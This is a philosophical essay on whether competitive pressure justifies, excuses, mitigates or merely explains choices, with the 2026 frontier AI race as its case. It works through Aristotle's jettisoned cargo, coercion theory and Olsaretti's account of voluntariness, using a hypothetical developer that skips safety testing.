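# Moral responsibility for choices made under competitive pressure

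## What AI leaders claim about the race, and four ways to judge the claim

Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing ground to rivals if one holds back and they do not. Firms, athletes, scientists and governments all face it, and often cite it when someone objects to what they did. Moral philosophers ask what this defense achieves. It might show that the act was permissible, free the agent from blame for a wrong act, reduce the blame, or only explain why the agent acted. The philosophy of unwelcome choices, which goes back to Aristotle, supplies most of the tools for telling these apart. A current case is the race among frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Many of the people who run these companies think the technology could do catastrophic harm but build it anyway, and they usually cite the other companies as part of the reason.

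In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They expected AI systems to take over much of AI research, and feared that progress would then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. Some of the signatories put this pressure on one another, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

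On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless". He proposed three steps, sorted by who would have to act. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate to limit the rate of progress, though some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. By sorting the steps this way, Amodei concedes that a company can take some precautions alone, which matters when assigning blame.

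Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, followed with posts on 14 September. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies should first do what they can themselves, without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026) reproduces the posts at length. Bloomberg's report, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), dates them to Sunday the 13th, probably because of a time zone difference.

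The line about recklessness commits Altman to little, because calling a risk reckless already means that nobody had a good enough reason to take it, so competition cannot justify it. He then committed himself to a standard that a company can fail to meet, saying that pressure should not let capabilities get ahead of "alignment and monitoring", the methods by which developers make a model pursue the aims they intend and watch what it does. The word "American" leaves pressure from China unaddressed. Altman said the companies will need their government's help with international coordination, but he did not say what pressure from China might justify in the meantime.

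Amodei (2026) returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted a slower pace. Anthropic had by then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei also argued in the essay that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. That view is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that they have no choice.

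Some people reject the plea outright. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and should "stop pretending" that they need permission. His argument is much stronger against the two companies together than against either one alone, because a company that slowed down alone would leave the frontier to the other. Antitrust law might also prevent the two competitors from agreeing to hold back, as Felstead (2026) pointed out in June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Felstead had earlier warned, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety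 Risks* (2025), that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial collaboration.

Sacks also suspected a bid for regulatory capture, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same charge, that Amodei's rules would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. A self-interested speaker can still be right about the pressure, but self-interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

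### What "no choice" can mean

A company can always decline to train or release a model. When AI leaders say they have no choice, they mean that the alternatives are unacceptable, but different leaders have different alternatives in mind.

One test is whether slowing down would ruin the company. AI developers compete for customers, capital and researchers, according to Business Standard's survey of the slowdown debate. A company that slows alone could lose some of each, and one with thin funding might not recover. But the leading companies are badly placed to claim that they would fail rather than just lose ground. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to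 the public. Such a company would need figures to support a claim that slowing down would ruin it.

A company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible, then use recruitment, customers and publicity to make other companies copy them. For example, Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. He thinks this works best from the front, since a leader has more influence on the rest. He grants that it also works less powerfully from further back, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi picks up both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that a company can set an example from second place and that a leader that races in order to set one induces others to race as well. Whoever is right,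 losing influence would take away some of the company's power to do good but would not threaten its survival.

AI leaders also fear that someone worse would win. For Amodei the worse party is an authoritarian state. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 September that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His "can't" means "must not". President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026). The worse party may also be a rival company. In a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader named Roger Dearnaley supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves fast and 60% if anyone else does. On those numbers, if Anthropic alone stopped,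 the chance of things going well would fall by 20 percentage points. The numbers are his illustration, and the argument depends on the gap between them, which each company is inclined to estimate in its own favour. The fear of a worse winner is one form of the replacement argument, the claim that holding back is pointless or harmful because somebody else would do the same thing.

The more modest form of the claim is futility, the idea that slowing down alone would change nothing. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, came close to this when he commented on the employees' statement. He wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. Taken literally, the quoted words are about what companies are willing to do. It doesn't follow that they can't stop, or that one company stopping would achieve nothing.

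Of these four pleas, only ruin is naturally a request for an excuse. A leader who says the company would have collapsed can admit that the release was wrong and ask us to understand. A leader who cites influence or a worse winner is saying that going ahead was right and so needs no excuse. A leader who cites futility also defends the decision, but more weakly, by arguing that nobody had a duty to make a sacrifice that would achieve nothing.

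Leaders often mix these pleas, and asking whether they would stop if all the others did helps to separate them. Thezvi wanted Amodei to answer that question. Amodei gave three grounds against a pause: authoritarian states must not win the race, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first concerns competition. If the other two are enough by themselves to rule out a pause, then a pause would be wrong even if everyone agreed to it, and the defence does not depend on what rivals do.

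A formal model of a two-player race draws a similar distinction. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which comes from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It has four parameters: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Different values produce four situations. In "Safe Harmony" both players pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The plea "we would stop if they did" fits Trust best, because reliable assurance about the rival would remove the reason to race. The laggard in Subversion can't make that plea, because the leader has already stopped.

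### Justification, excuse, mitigation and mere explanation

A courier drives through a red light. A cyclist swerves to avoid the van, falls and breaks her wrist.

Suppose the courier had a colleague bleeding badly in the passenger seat, no ambulance could have come in time, and he slowed down, sounded the horn and looked both ways. Most people would say he did nothing wrong. He has a justification, a reason that makes an act permissible in the circumstances. He may still owe the cyclist an apology and her medical costs, but she cannot say he should have waited for the green light.

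In another version of the case, the colleague is replaced by a stranger who holds a knife to the courier's ribs and orders him to drive on without slowing. It is still wrong to put a cyclist in that much danger to save oneself, and a bystander who could have stopped the van would have been right to do so. But few of us would have refused the order, and blaming the courier seems out of place. He has an excuse, meaning a fact that makes it inappropriate to blame the agent even though the act was wrong.

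In another version of the case, there is no knife. The courier's manager has warned him that he will be fired if one more parcel is late, his rent is due, and he has been driving for eleven hours. He still should have stopped at the light. We blame him, though less than we would blame a driver with nothing at stake, and we also partly blame the manager. The pressure on the courier is a mitigating factor, which means it lowers the blame he deserves without removing it.

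In the last version, the courier wants a weekly bonus for the most deliveries, and a rival who runs red lights will win it unless the courier runs them too. We now know why he did it, but we blame him as much as before. The rival's conduct is a mere explanation, a fact that explains why someone acted but doesn't change how much we blame them. The pressure on the courier is real, so showing that pressure existed, or even that it caused the act, is not enough to change the verdict.

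Someone whose act is justified may repeat it, and others may help, whereas others still have reason to prevent an act that is merely excused, by law if necessary. A leader who says "we cannot slow down alone, so please make all of us slow down" is at least treating the present pace as something to be prevented, which is in tension with claiming that each step at that pace is fully justified. The two positions don't contradict each other, though, because a step may be a company's best option while its rivals race and still belong to a pattern that everyone should want to end.

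### The eight-week case

A frontier developer has trained a new model. Its safety staff say the model needs eight more weeks of testing, for instance to find out whether users could get around its safeguards and use it to carry out serious cyberattacks. A rival will release a comparable model in three weeks, and the developer releases its own now.

The numbers are invented but plausible. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay was to the start of training, not the release of a finished model, but it suggests how much a few weeks matter to these companies.

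When a chief executive defends releasing a half-tested model by saying "We could not wait," she could mean any of four things. If she means that her model is still safer than the rival's and that the public is better off if customers settle on hers first, she is offering a justification, and she needs evidence about both models to support it. If she means that the company's lenders would have withdrawn and that nobody in her position could have been expected to let the company fail, she is conceding that the release was wrong and offering an excuse. If she means that she should have waited, but her board was pressing her and she had two days to decide, she is asking for mitigation. If she means only that the industry works this way, she has explained the release without giving a reason to blame her less. A speaker can shift between these meanings as objections come in, for example by first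 claiming that her model is safer and later citing the pressure she was under.

The verdict can also differ between parts of one decision. A reason that justifies releasing the model early might do nothing to justify telling customers that testing was complete.

In the example, the developer would release five weeks after its rival if it finished all eight weeks of testing, or three weeks before its rival if it released now. It could also release on the same day as the rival, with three of the eight weeks done. Fear of falling behind can therefore explain skipping at most five weeks of testing, and the wish to be first explains skipping the other three. Other options are to give the model to a small group of vetted users, publish a list of the tests the developer has not run, or ask the rival to delay as well, if antitrust law allows it.

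The verdict depends on several facts that are still unknown, including how much harm the missing tests might have prevented, how carefully the rival tests its own model, and how long the developer could survive in second place. It also depends on why the rival chose its release date, since the rival may have hurried only because the developer had announced an early release the month before.

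## Aristotle on cargo thrown overboard and orders from a tyrant

Aristotle examined the excuse of having no choice in the fourth century BC, in his main work on ethics, the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He opens its third book by saying that we praise and blame people for what they do voluntarily, but pardon and sometimes pity them for what they do involuntarily. He therefore needs to say which acts are voluntary, and he thinks lawmakers need to know too, because they hand out rewards and punishments. The discussion takes up a few pages of *Book III* in the Standard Ebooks edition, translated by F. H. Peters.

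### Why the captain acts voluntarily

Aristotle counts an act as involuntary if a person does it under compulsion or through ignorance. An act is compelled only if its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it, as when a whirlwind carries a man off or other people take him away by force.

He then turns to two harder cases. In the first, a tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless he obeys an order to do something disgraceful. In the second, a captain throws his ship's cargo overboard in a storm. Aristotle says that nobody throws property away for nothing, but any sensible person would do it to save himself and his crew.

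Aristotle calls these acts mixed because nobody would choose them for their own sake, but the agent chooses them in the circumstances. He thinks they are closer to voluntary acts than to involuntary ones. The captain moves his arms by his own decision and could keep them still. Acts are particular, so we have to judge them by what the agent wanted when he acted, given the alternative he faced. During the storm the captain wants the cargo gone, even though he would never throw it overboard in calm weather.

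If the moment of choice is what counts, later events can't change the verdict. The captain still acted sensibly even if the storm dies down an hour after the cargo goes over. Likewise, the developer in the eight-week case, which cuts its safety testing short to release before a rival, hasn't made a worse decision if the rival then postpones, or a better one if no attacker happens to exploit the model.

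Aristotle also considers the claim that attractive things compel us, since they lie outside us and pull us. He replies that every act would then be compelled, because people always act for the sake of something pleasant or noble. He also calls it absurd to take credit for our noble acts while blaming our disgraceful ones on pleasant things. The same reply applies to a chief executive who credits her company's growth to her own judgment and blames its haste on the market. In the eight-week case, the developer skips three of the weeks only because it wants to be first, which is an ordinary temptation.

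Thomas Hobbes also used the example of the ship in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), but he considered the captain's act simply free, where Aristotle had called it mixed. Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear of sinking is free by that definition, since nothing prevents him from keeping them. Hobbes concluded that fear and liberty "are consistent". His other example was a man who pays a debt only because he fears prison.

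This is arguably a very minimal kind of freedom, because even someone who hands his purse to a robber has it. But Hobbes did not conclude that everyone who acts from fear deserves blame. In chapter 27 he wrote that a man who breaks the law in terror of immediate death is "totally excused", because no law can oblige him to give up his own preservation. So a chief executive who acted from fear may still have acted freely, and whether she is to blame is a separate question.

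Some commentators think Aristotle's definition of a mixed action covers far too many acts. Karen Nielsen (2007), in *Dirtying Aristotle's Hands?*, pointed out that nobody ties their shoelaces, takes bad-tasting medicine or empties a chamber pot for its own sake, yet these are plainly voluntary acts. She argues that "mixed act" is not a category in Aristotle's considered theory. David Bostock objected that every act is a response to the circumstances of the time, so the captain's act is not a special case. Gillard (2018), in *Aristotle on Virtuous Disharmony*, discusses both objections and tries to save the category by narrowing it. On his reading, someone who performs a mixed action acts against their settled dispositions for a further purpose. A good captain spends most of his working life taking care of cargo, so throwing it away is hard for him in a way that tying his shoes is not.

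With Gillard's version, we can ask whether a company's choice goes against its own habits. Aristotle thought that we acquire dispositions by repeating acts. A developer that normally finishes its tests, but once cuts them short with great reluctance, resembles the captain. If it cuts them short before every release, it has no disposition to finish them and is no longer acting against its habits, even if its managers still describe each release as an emergency.

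### Praise, blame, pardon and the acts one should die rather than do

Calling an act mixed means that the agent did it and had some reason to, but it leaves open whether the reason was good enough. Crisp's translation of Book III describes mixed actions as "worthy of choice" at the time, which makes it sound as if they are always right. Peters translates the same phrase as "desired or chosen", which doesn't imply that. Peters's wording fits the argument better, because Aristotle goes straight on to say that we blame people for some of these acts.

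Aristotle says we sometimes praise people who endure something disgraceful or painful for the sake of a great and noble result. We blame them if they endure the worst disgrace for a trifling result or for none. We pardon people, though we don't praise them, when they do wrong under pressure that is, in the Standard Ebooks translation, "too strong for human nature and which no one could bear". He adds that a person should refuse some acts even if the alternative is the most painful death.

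How we judge a man who obeys a tyrant depends on what he is ordered to do and what he is threatened with. If he crawls across the market square to stop the tyrant from killing his children, we admire him. If he informs on a friend just to keep a comfortable post at court, we blame him. If he gives up the friend's name after days of torture, we pardon him. But if the tyrant orders him to poison the city's wells, he must refuse, even if the alternative is torture.

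Aristotle's example of an act that one must refuse is matricide. In Greek legend, Alcmaeon's mother accepted a necklace as a bribe to send his father to a war in which the father knew he would die. Before leaving, the father charged his son with avenging him. In a lost play by Euripides, Alcmaeon pleaded that circumstances had compelled him to kill his mother. Aristotle calls the supposed compulsion absurd. He doesn't deny that Alcmaeon was under pressure, but he holds that no pressure of that kind could count as compulsion to kill one's mother.

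The four responses correspond roughly to the verdicts on the courier who ran a red light. An act that deserves praise is justified, and pardoning an act is close to excusing it. When we blame someone for doing a disgraceful thing for a trifling gain, the pressure only explains what he did. Aristotle does not discuss mitigation here, although it would be natural to blame someone less for giving in to a serious threat than to a slight one.

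Reed (2021) argues in *Overstraining Human Nature in the Nicomachean Ethics* that at least some of the people Aristotle pardons do wrong voluntarily although a right act is available, and that Aristotle would think a rare person could perform it. This reading is hard to reconcile with Aristotle's words "no one could bear", and Reed has to suppose that the rare person overcomes the limits of human nature by identifying with the divine part of the soul. But it explains pardon well. We can admit that a man under torture might have held out and still think it unfair to blame him for failing to do what almost nobody could do.

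That standard is hard for a company to meet. The chief executive in the eight-week case would have to show that the prospect of losing customers to a rival was more than human beings can bear, yet people in her position do bear it. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that managers can accept losing ground to rivals, although Anthropic could absorb the loss more easily than a weaker company could.

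Aristotle says it is scarcely possible to lay down rules for deciding which evil to accept, because the cases differ in so many ways. He adds that sticking to the decision is harder still, since the thing we fear is usually painful and the thing we are under pressure to do is disgraceful. A board might resolve in January to finish all eight weeks of testing whatever happens. That will be much harder in March, when the rival announces its date and the directors can see what they could lose by waiting.

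### Whether a right act can still be shameful

If the developer was right to release the model early, should its chief executive still be ashamed of it? Philosophers say that someone has dirty hands if he does something wrong in doing what he ought to do, all things considered. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought such acts were possible.

Michael Stocker (1989), in *Dirty Hands and Conflicts of Values and of Desires in Aristotle's Ethics*, argues that for Aristotle some mixed actions are right and even obligatory but still shameful. Martha Nussbaum commends Aristotle for having no sympathy with people so anxious to avoid blame that they can't make a necessary decision.

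The best evidence for Stocker's reading is Aristotle's statement that we praise people for enduring something disgraceful. He doesn't say that a good enough result removes the disgrace, and if it did, it would be odd to say that they endured it. Stocker also argues that a base deed damages the life of the person who does it, even if he does it for the best. For Aristotle, a good life requires honour and self-esteem, which Stocker thinks nobody can keep after doing something base. Van Straalen (2018), in *Remorse and Virtue Ethics*, calls that a hard thesis to defend and finds Nielsen's case against dirty hands in Aristotle convincing.

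Nielsen holds that, for Aristotle, an act that is voluntary and right in the circumstances cannot also be shameful or wrong in those circumstances. She appeals to his discussion of shame in *Book 4*, where he writes that "the good man will never voluntarily do bad actions" (trans. W. D. Ross). In the passage on the storm and the tyrant, Aristotle says that mixed actions are voluntary when the agent does them. A good person will perform the mixed action that is right, and since a good person never voluntarily does anything bad, that action can't be bad.

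Nielsen also cites the *Rhetoric*, where Aristotle gives throwing away one's shield in battle as an example of a shameful deed and traces it to cowardice. If shameful deeds are those that come from vice, someone who obeys the tyrant for a good enough reason has nothing to be ashamed of, because he doesn't act from cowardice or any other vice.

How far these texts settle the matter depends on how far we can rely on the chapter on shame. Raymond, in *Shame and Virtue in Aristotle*, observes that both of its main arguments seem to conflict with other things Aristotle says, and that neither is fully persuasive as it stands. The chapter also creates a difficulty for one easy defence of Nielsen, which is that the man who obeys the tyrant endures only other people's contempt and has done nothing truly disgraceful. Aristotle says in the same chapter that we should avoid acts that are disgraceful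 only in public opinion as well as those that really are.

Nielsen has a better reply, which is to treat "disgraceful" as Aristotle treats "involuntary". Throwing cargo away is involuntary in the abstract but voluntary in the storm. Similarly, crawling before a tyrant might be disgraceful in the abstract but not when it saves one's children. Aristotle never draws this parallel, but it fits his insistence on judging the particular act, and it removes the conflict between the two books. Nielsen's reading is therefore better, though her opponents can still cite Aristotle's remark that people are praised for enduring disgrace.

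Philosophers can accept dirty hands without finding them in Aristotle. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, argues that an act required by necessity may remain wrong, because it still wrongs people even when it is permissible all things considered. If she is right, people can have a complaint even against a justified act. The chief executive could be right to release the model and still wrong the people she exposed to attacks, and she might owe them some repair. But Eggert's view and Stocker's both concern what remains to be said about an act already shown to be right, so neither helps the executive show that the release was right.

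### What the storm example assumes

The captain's decision is easy, largely because of details that Aristotle didn't need to spell out. The storm has already arrived, and the captain can't put in to port, consult the owners of the cargo or wait for a better forecast. He may not know that keeping the cargo will sink the ship or that throwing it overboard will save it, but he has to act on what he can see. Aoiz and Febres-Cordero (2025), in *Aristotle, the jettison and the νοῦν ἔχοντες*, read the Greek phrase in their title, "those who have sense", as referring to the most basic level of practical reason, so the captain needs no special wisdom to see what to do.

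The chief executive has three weeks before the rival's release, which is long enough to weigh her other options and check her forecast. Unlike a captain in a storm, who can see the waves, she is acting on a belief about what a competitor will do. She resembles the captain more as the release date approaches, provided she hasn't wasted the time she had.

The captain also sacrifices property to save lives, which are worth more, and almost nobody would want him to do the reverse. Di Nucci (2014), in *Aristotle and Double Effect*, adds that the cargo would presumably be lost if the ship sank, so the captain's choice takes nothing from the owners that they would otherwise have kept. The tyrant's victim is in a harder position. Di Nucci says the cases would match only if the tyrant threatened both to kill the family and to bring about the base thing if the victim refused.

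In the eight-week case, the developer may be doing the reverse, risking lives to save the cargo. It accepts a greater risk of serious cyberattacks to keep its customers, and a cyberattack on a hospital can kill people. The chief executive might answer that the public's safety is already lost, like cargo on a sinking ship, because the rival's model will expose people to the same attacks three weeks later. But that doesn't follow from the rival's release date. The rival may have tested its model properly, and even if it hasn't, attackers may be able to do more with two models that have different weaknesses than with one.

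In Peters's translation, a man throws away "his property", which makes the example simpler than most real voyages, because a merchant ship usually carries other people's goods. The captain may be right to throw a merchant's wine into the sea, but it seems unfair for that merchant to bear the whole loss when the sacrifice also saved everyone else's property.

The *Digest*, a collection of Roman legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, preserves a rule of sea law that Roman jurists credited to the island of Rhodes. If the crew throws goods overboard to lighten a ship, the shipowner and everyone else whose property is saved must share the loss in proportion to the value of their saved property. Maritime law still has this rule, now called general average, from an old use of "average" to mean loss or damage at sea.

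For example, a ship worth 400 gold coins might carry three merchants' goods, worth 300, 200 and 100. If the captain throws the goods worth 100 overboard and the ship survives, the loss is a tenth of the total value of 1,000. Under the modern method, everyone bears a tenth of what they had at stake, so the shipowner pays 40, the other two merchants pay 30 and 20, and the merchant who lost his goods bears the remaining 10. He can claim the 90 from the others even though the captain did nothing wrong.

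The rule also makes it easier for the captain to choose well. He can throw over whatever is heaviest and cheapest without worrying that he is ruining one merchant to rescue another. Each merchant has reason to accept the rule before the voyage, when nobody knows whose goods will have to be thrown over.

Developers have no such arrangement with the people their models put at risk. Suppose that releasing early is worth $20 million to the developer, and that skipping the tests adds a 2% chance of an attack that would cost other people $500 million. The expected cost to those people is $10 million. The gain is twice that, but the developer keeps it, and the victims of an attack bear the $500 million unless somebody makes the developer pay. Unlike the merchants, they had no reason to agree to this in advance. Money also couldn't make up for every loss. The Roman jurists held that no one can put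 a price on the body of a free person, so the rule divides the loss of goods but doesn't count deaths.

A case from business falls between the storm and the early release. Gillard takes it from Karen Stohr, who writes on virtue ethics. In a sudden downturn, a good employer must lay off half of her loyal staff or the whole firm will fail. The people she dismisses have done nothing to deserve it, and she ought to find dismissing them painful. But they worked for the firm, had shared in its success, and would have lost their jobs anyway if it had closed. Most people harmed by a cyberattack have no such connection with the developer whose model the attackers used. Some members of the public do gain from getting a better model sooner, but they aren't necessarily the ones who suffer the attack.

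One difference favours the developer. The captain intends to lose the cargo, because shedding its weight saves the ship. The developer doesn't intend any cyberattack and would be glad if none occurred. According to the doctrine of double effect, which Di Nucci compares with Aristotle's cases, a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose is sometimes permissible as a foreseen side effect. But the usual versions of the doctrine also require a reason serious enough to outweigh the harm, and the chief executive still has to supply one.

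The chief executive might reply that the public is aboard the ship too, because everyone will suffer if a reckless company or an authoritarian state takes the lead in AI. Some AI leaders see the race this way. If they are right, the public has a stake in the developer's survival and might reasonably accept some risk for it. But members of the public would then be in the merchants' position, and could ask for a share of what their sacrifice saves. The chief executive would also need evidence that losing this particular race endangers the public, and the eight-week case provides none. The rival's release threatens the developer's sales, but so far it gives no one else a reason to sacrifice anything.

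## Whether competition can coerce anyone

Aristotle's tyrant gives a man an order and threatens him with consequences if he disobeys, whereas a storm involves no order or threat. A rival company is made up of people making decisions, but it usually gives no orders, so it has something in common with both. When a chief executive says that competition forced her to release a model early, she could mean that somebody coerced her, or only that conditions were bad. Philosophers commonly think that coercion reduces the victim's responsibility, so it is tempting to describe competition as coercion.

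### What counts as a threat

Most recent work on coercion starts from an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. He listed conditions that must all hold before one person coerces another into not doing something. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, there are six. If a robber coerces a woman into giving up her purse, then:

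1. He aims to stop her from keeping it.
2. He communicates a claim to her.
3. He claims that if she keeps the purse, he will do something that makes keeping it less desirable to her than handing it over.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not keep the purse.
6. Part of her reason is to make it less likely that he will do what he announced.

The early release in the eight-week case isn't coerced. Coercion would require the rival to be trying to stop the developer from finishing its tests, but the rival would welcome the developer finishing them and reaching the market late. The rival's release also isn't a penalty for testing, because it will happen whatever the developer does.

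Nozick's full version counts slightly more cases as coercion, because the person making the threat needn't want the victim to comply. The course notes *Coercion* (2026) illustrate this with a gunman who demands your money but has bet that you will refuse. He hopes you refuse, but he still coerces you if you pay. Nozick instead requires that the gunman decided to shoot people who refuse partly because this makes refusing worse for them. An ordinary rival fails this condition too, since it releases its model to win customers, not to make safety testing expensive for other companies.

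The same condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer says he will close his factory if the staff vote for a union. If he chose to close it in order to deter them, he is threatening them. If he would close it after such a vote for other reasons, and tells them only so that they can plan, he is warning them. It is disputed whether he is threatening or warning them if he has those other reasons but announces the closure to influence the vote. A rival that announces its release date is at most giving a warning.

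A rival could still make a conditional threat. It might tell the developer, "If you wait, we will halve our prices and take your customers," hoping the developer will rush out a faulty model and embarrass itself. Whether this is really a threat depends on the situation we compare the outcome with, which philosophers call the baseline. If a robber's victim refuses, he makes her worse off than she would normally be, while a travel agent who withholds a holiday from someone who won't pay leaves her where she was.

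Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and he saw that "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer relative to what the slave can predict, because refusing leaves him no worse off than usual, but a threat relative to how people ought to treat him. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

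A predictive baseline gives no stable answer about the price cut. The developer expected to keep its customers, so the cut would make it worse off than it expected. But if companies in the industry regularly undercut one another, price cuts are part of the normal course of events. Frankfurt had a similar worry. A second set of notes from the same course, also titled *Coercion* (2026), reports his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

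Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if the person making it will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights. The developer has no right to its customers. They are free to leave for a better product, and the rival is free to offer them one. So the rival threatens nothing the developer is entitled to, even if losing those customers would bankrupt it. The same is true of the price cut, unless it breaks competition law.

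A harder case is a rival that got ahead by skipping safety tests. If the rival had tested properly, the developer would have had more time, so the developer is arguably worse off than it ought to be. But the rival's negligence mainly wrongs the people it endangers. Even if the developer also has a complaint about unfair competition, the rival hasn't demanded anything from it.

Nozick denied that employers coerce a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation, because the employers act within their rights. Some philosophers reject moral baselines of this kind. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, objected that they make coercion an essentially moral concept. He would ask instead whether the employer is actively keeping the worker from something better, for example by preventing him from leaving an island where there is no other work. A rival might fit this description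 if it bought up all the computing capacity that the developer needed and then offered to rent some back on harsh terms. A rival that merely releases a better product makes the developer no offer, so ordinary competition doesn't coerce anyone on Zimmerman's view either. Almost all theorists hold that only people can coerce, not circumstances, according to Kiener, in *Coercion*.

The developer's lenders come closer to coercing it. Suppose they say they will withdraw their money unless the developer releases the model this month. They are attaching a consequence to a demand in the hope that the developer complies. On the moral baseline, this is a threat if they have contracted to lend for another year, but not if the loan has expired and they are free not to renew it. An engineer has a stronger claim to have been coerced if her manager says he will fire her unless she signs a false safety report,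 because he has no right to demand that. Some people inside a company can therefore be coerced even if the company is not.

Wertheimer's test requires both that there was a threat and that the victim had no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition depends on what the threatener demanded. In Kiener's examples, someone may damage a car to avoid losing an arm, but may not kill a person to save some flowers. If the lenders did break their contract, that might excuse the developer for skipping a minor test, but not for releasing a model that it expected criminals to use against hospitals.

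### Force without a coercer

The chief executive might accept all this and reply that she still had no real choice. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti has the best-known account of how that could be true. Olsaretti (2004), in *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, criticises libertarians who think that people choose voluntarily in a free market as long as nobody coerces them. Her account has four main premises:

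1. A person can be free to do several things and still not choose voluntarily.
2. A choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative.
3. An objective standard determines which alternatives are acceptable.
4. We can hold people responsible for certain costs of their choices only if they chose voluntarily.

It follows that someone might not be responsible for those costs even though nobody coerced her.

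*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases that Olsaretti uses to distinguish freedom from voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She wants to leave and nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the way. Daisy is free to leave but stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she can't get through, but she is happy there and has no wish to leave. Wendy is not free to leave, yet she stays voluntarily, because the fence is not her reason for staying.

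The standard has to be objective because otherwise people could escape responsibility by being fussy. A guest who finds every drink but champagne unacceptable still chooses champagne voluntarily. But Colburn points out that the chooser's beliefs about the facts matter. Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe because a robber points a gun at her, and she doesn't know that the gun is empty. She acts non-voluntarily because she believes she will die if she refuses. Her colleague Grace wrongly believes that the gun is empty, and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. Grace acts voluntarily, although she would have been shot if she had refused. *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti's reply to Colburn, accepts his point about beliefs.

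A chief executive could be in Hilda's position if she sincerely but wrongly believed that the lenders would withdraw. Colburn would say that the executive released the model non-voluntarily, but we may separately blame her for failing to find out. Unlike Hilda, who had no time to check the gun, she could have telephoned the lenders.

De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, complains that on Olsaretti's account people can be forced without anyone forcing them. This is true, but it's an objection only if "forced" has to mean that somebody did something to the victim. Daisy has no one to complain about, but her staying still doesn't show that she is content with the city.

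Olsaretti's account has a more serious limitation when applied to companies. She mainly considers workers who take dangerous jobs because they would otherwise starve, and asks whether we can tell them to put up with the harm because they chose the job. Those workers bear the danger themselves, whereas the developer imposes it on other people. Suppose a farmer who would otherwise starve sells his neighbours fruit that he knows is contaminated. Perhaps he had no acceptable alternative, and perhaps we should pardon him, but the neighbours didn't choose to take the risk and still have a claim against him. So even if the chief executive's choice was non-voluntary, it doesn't follow that the public should bear the harm it causes.

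### What makes an alternative unacceptable

Olsaretti suggests that an alternative is unacceptable if it falls below some standard of well-being. Her clearest example is having to give up a basic need such as food, water or shelter (Bornschein, *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, 2022).

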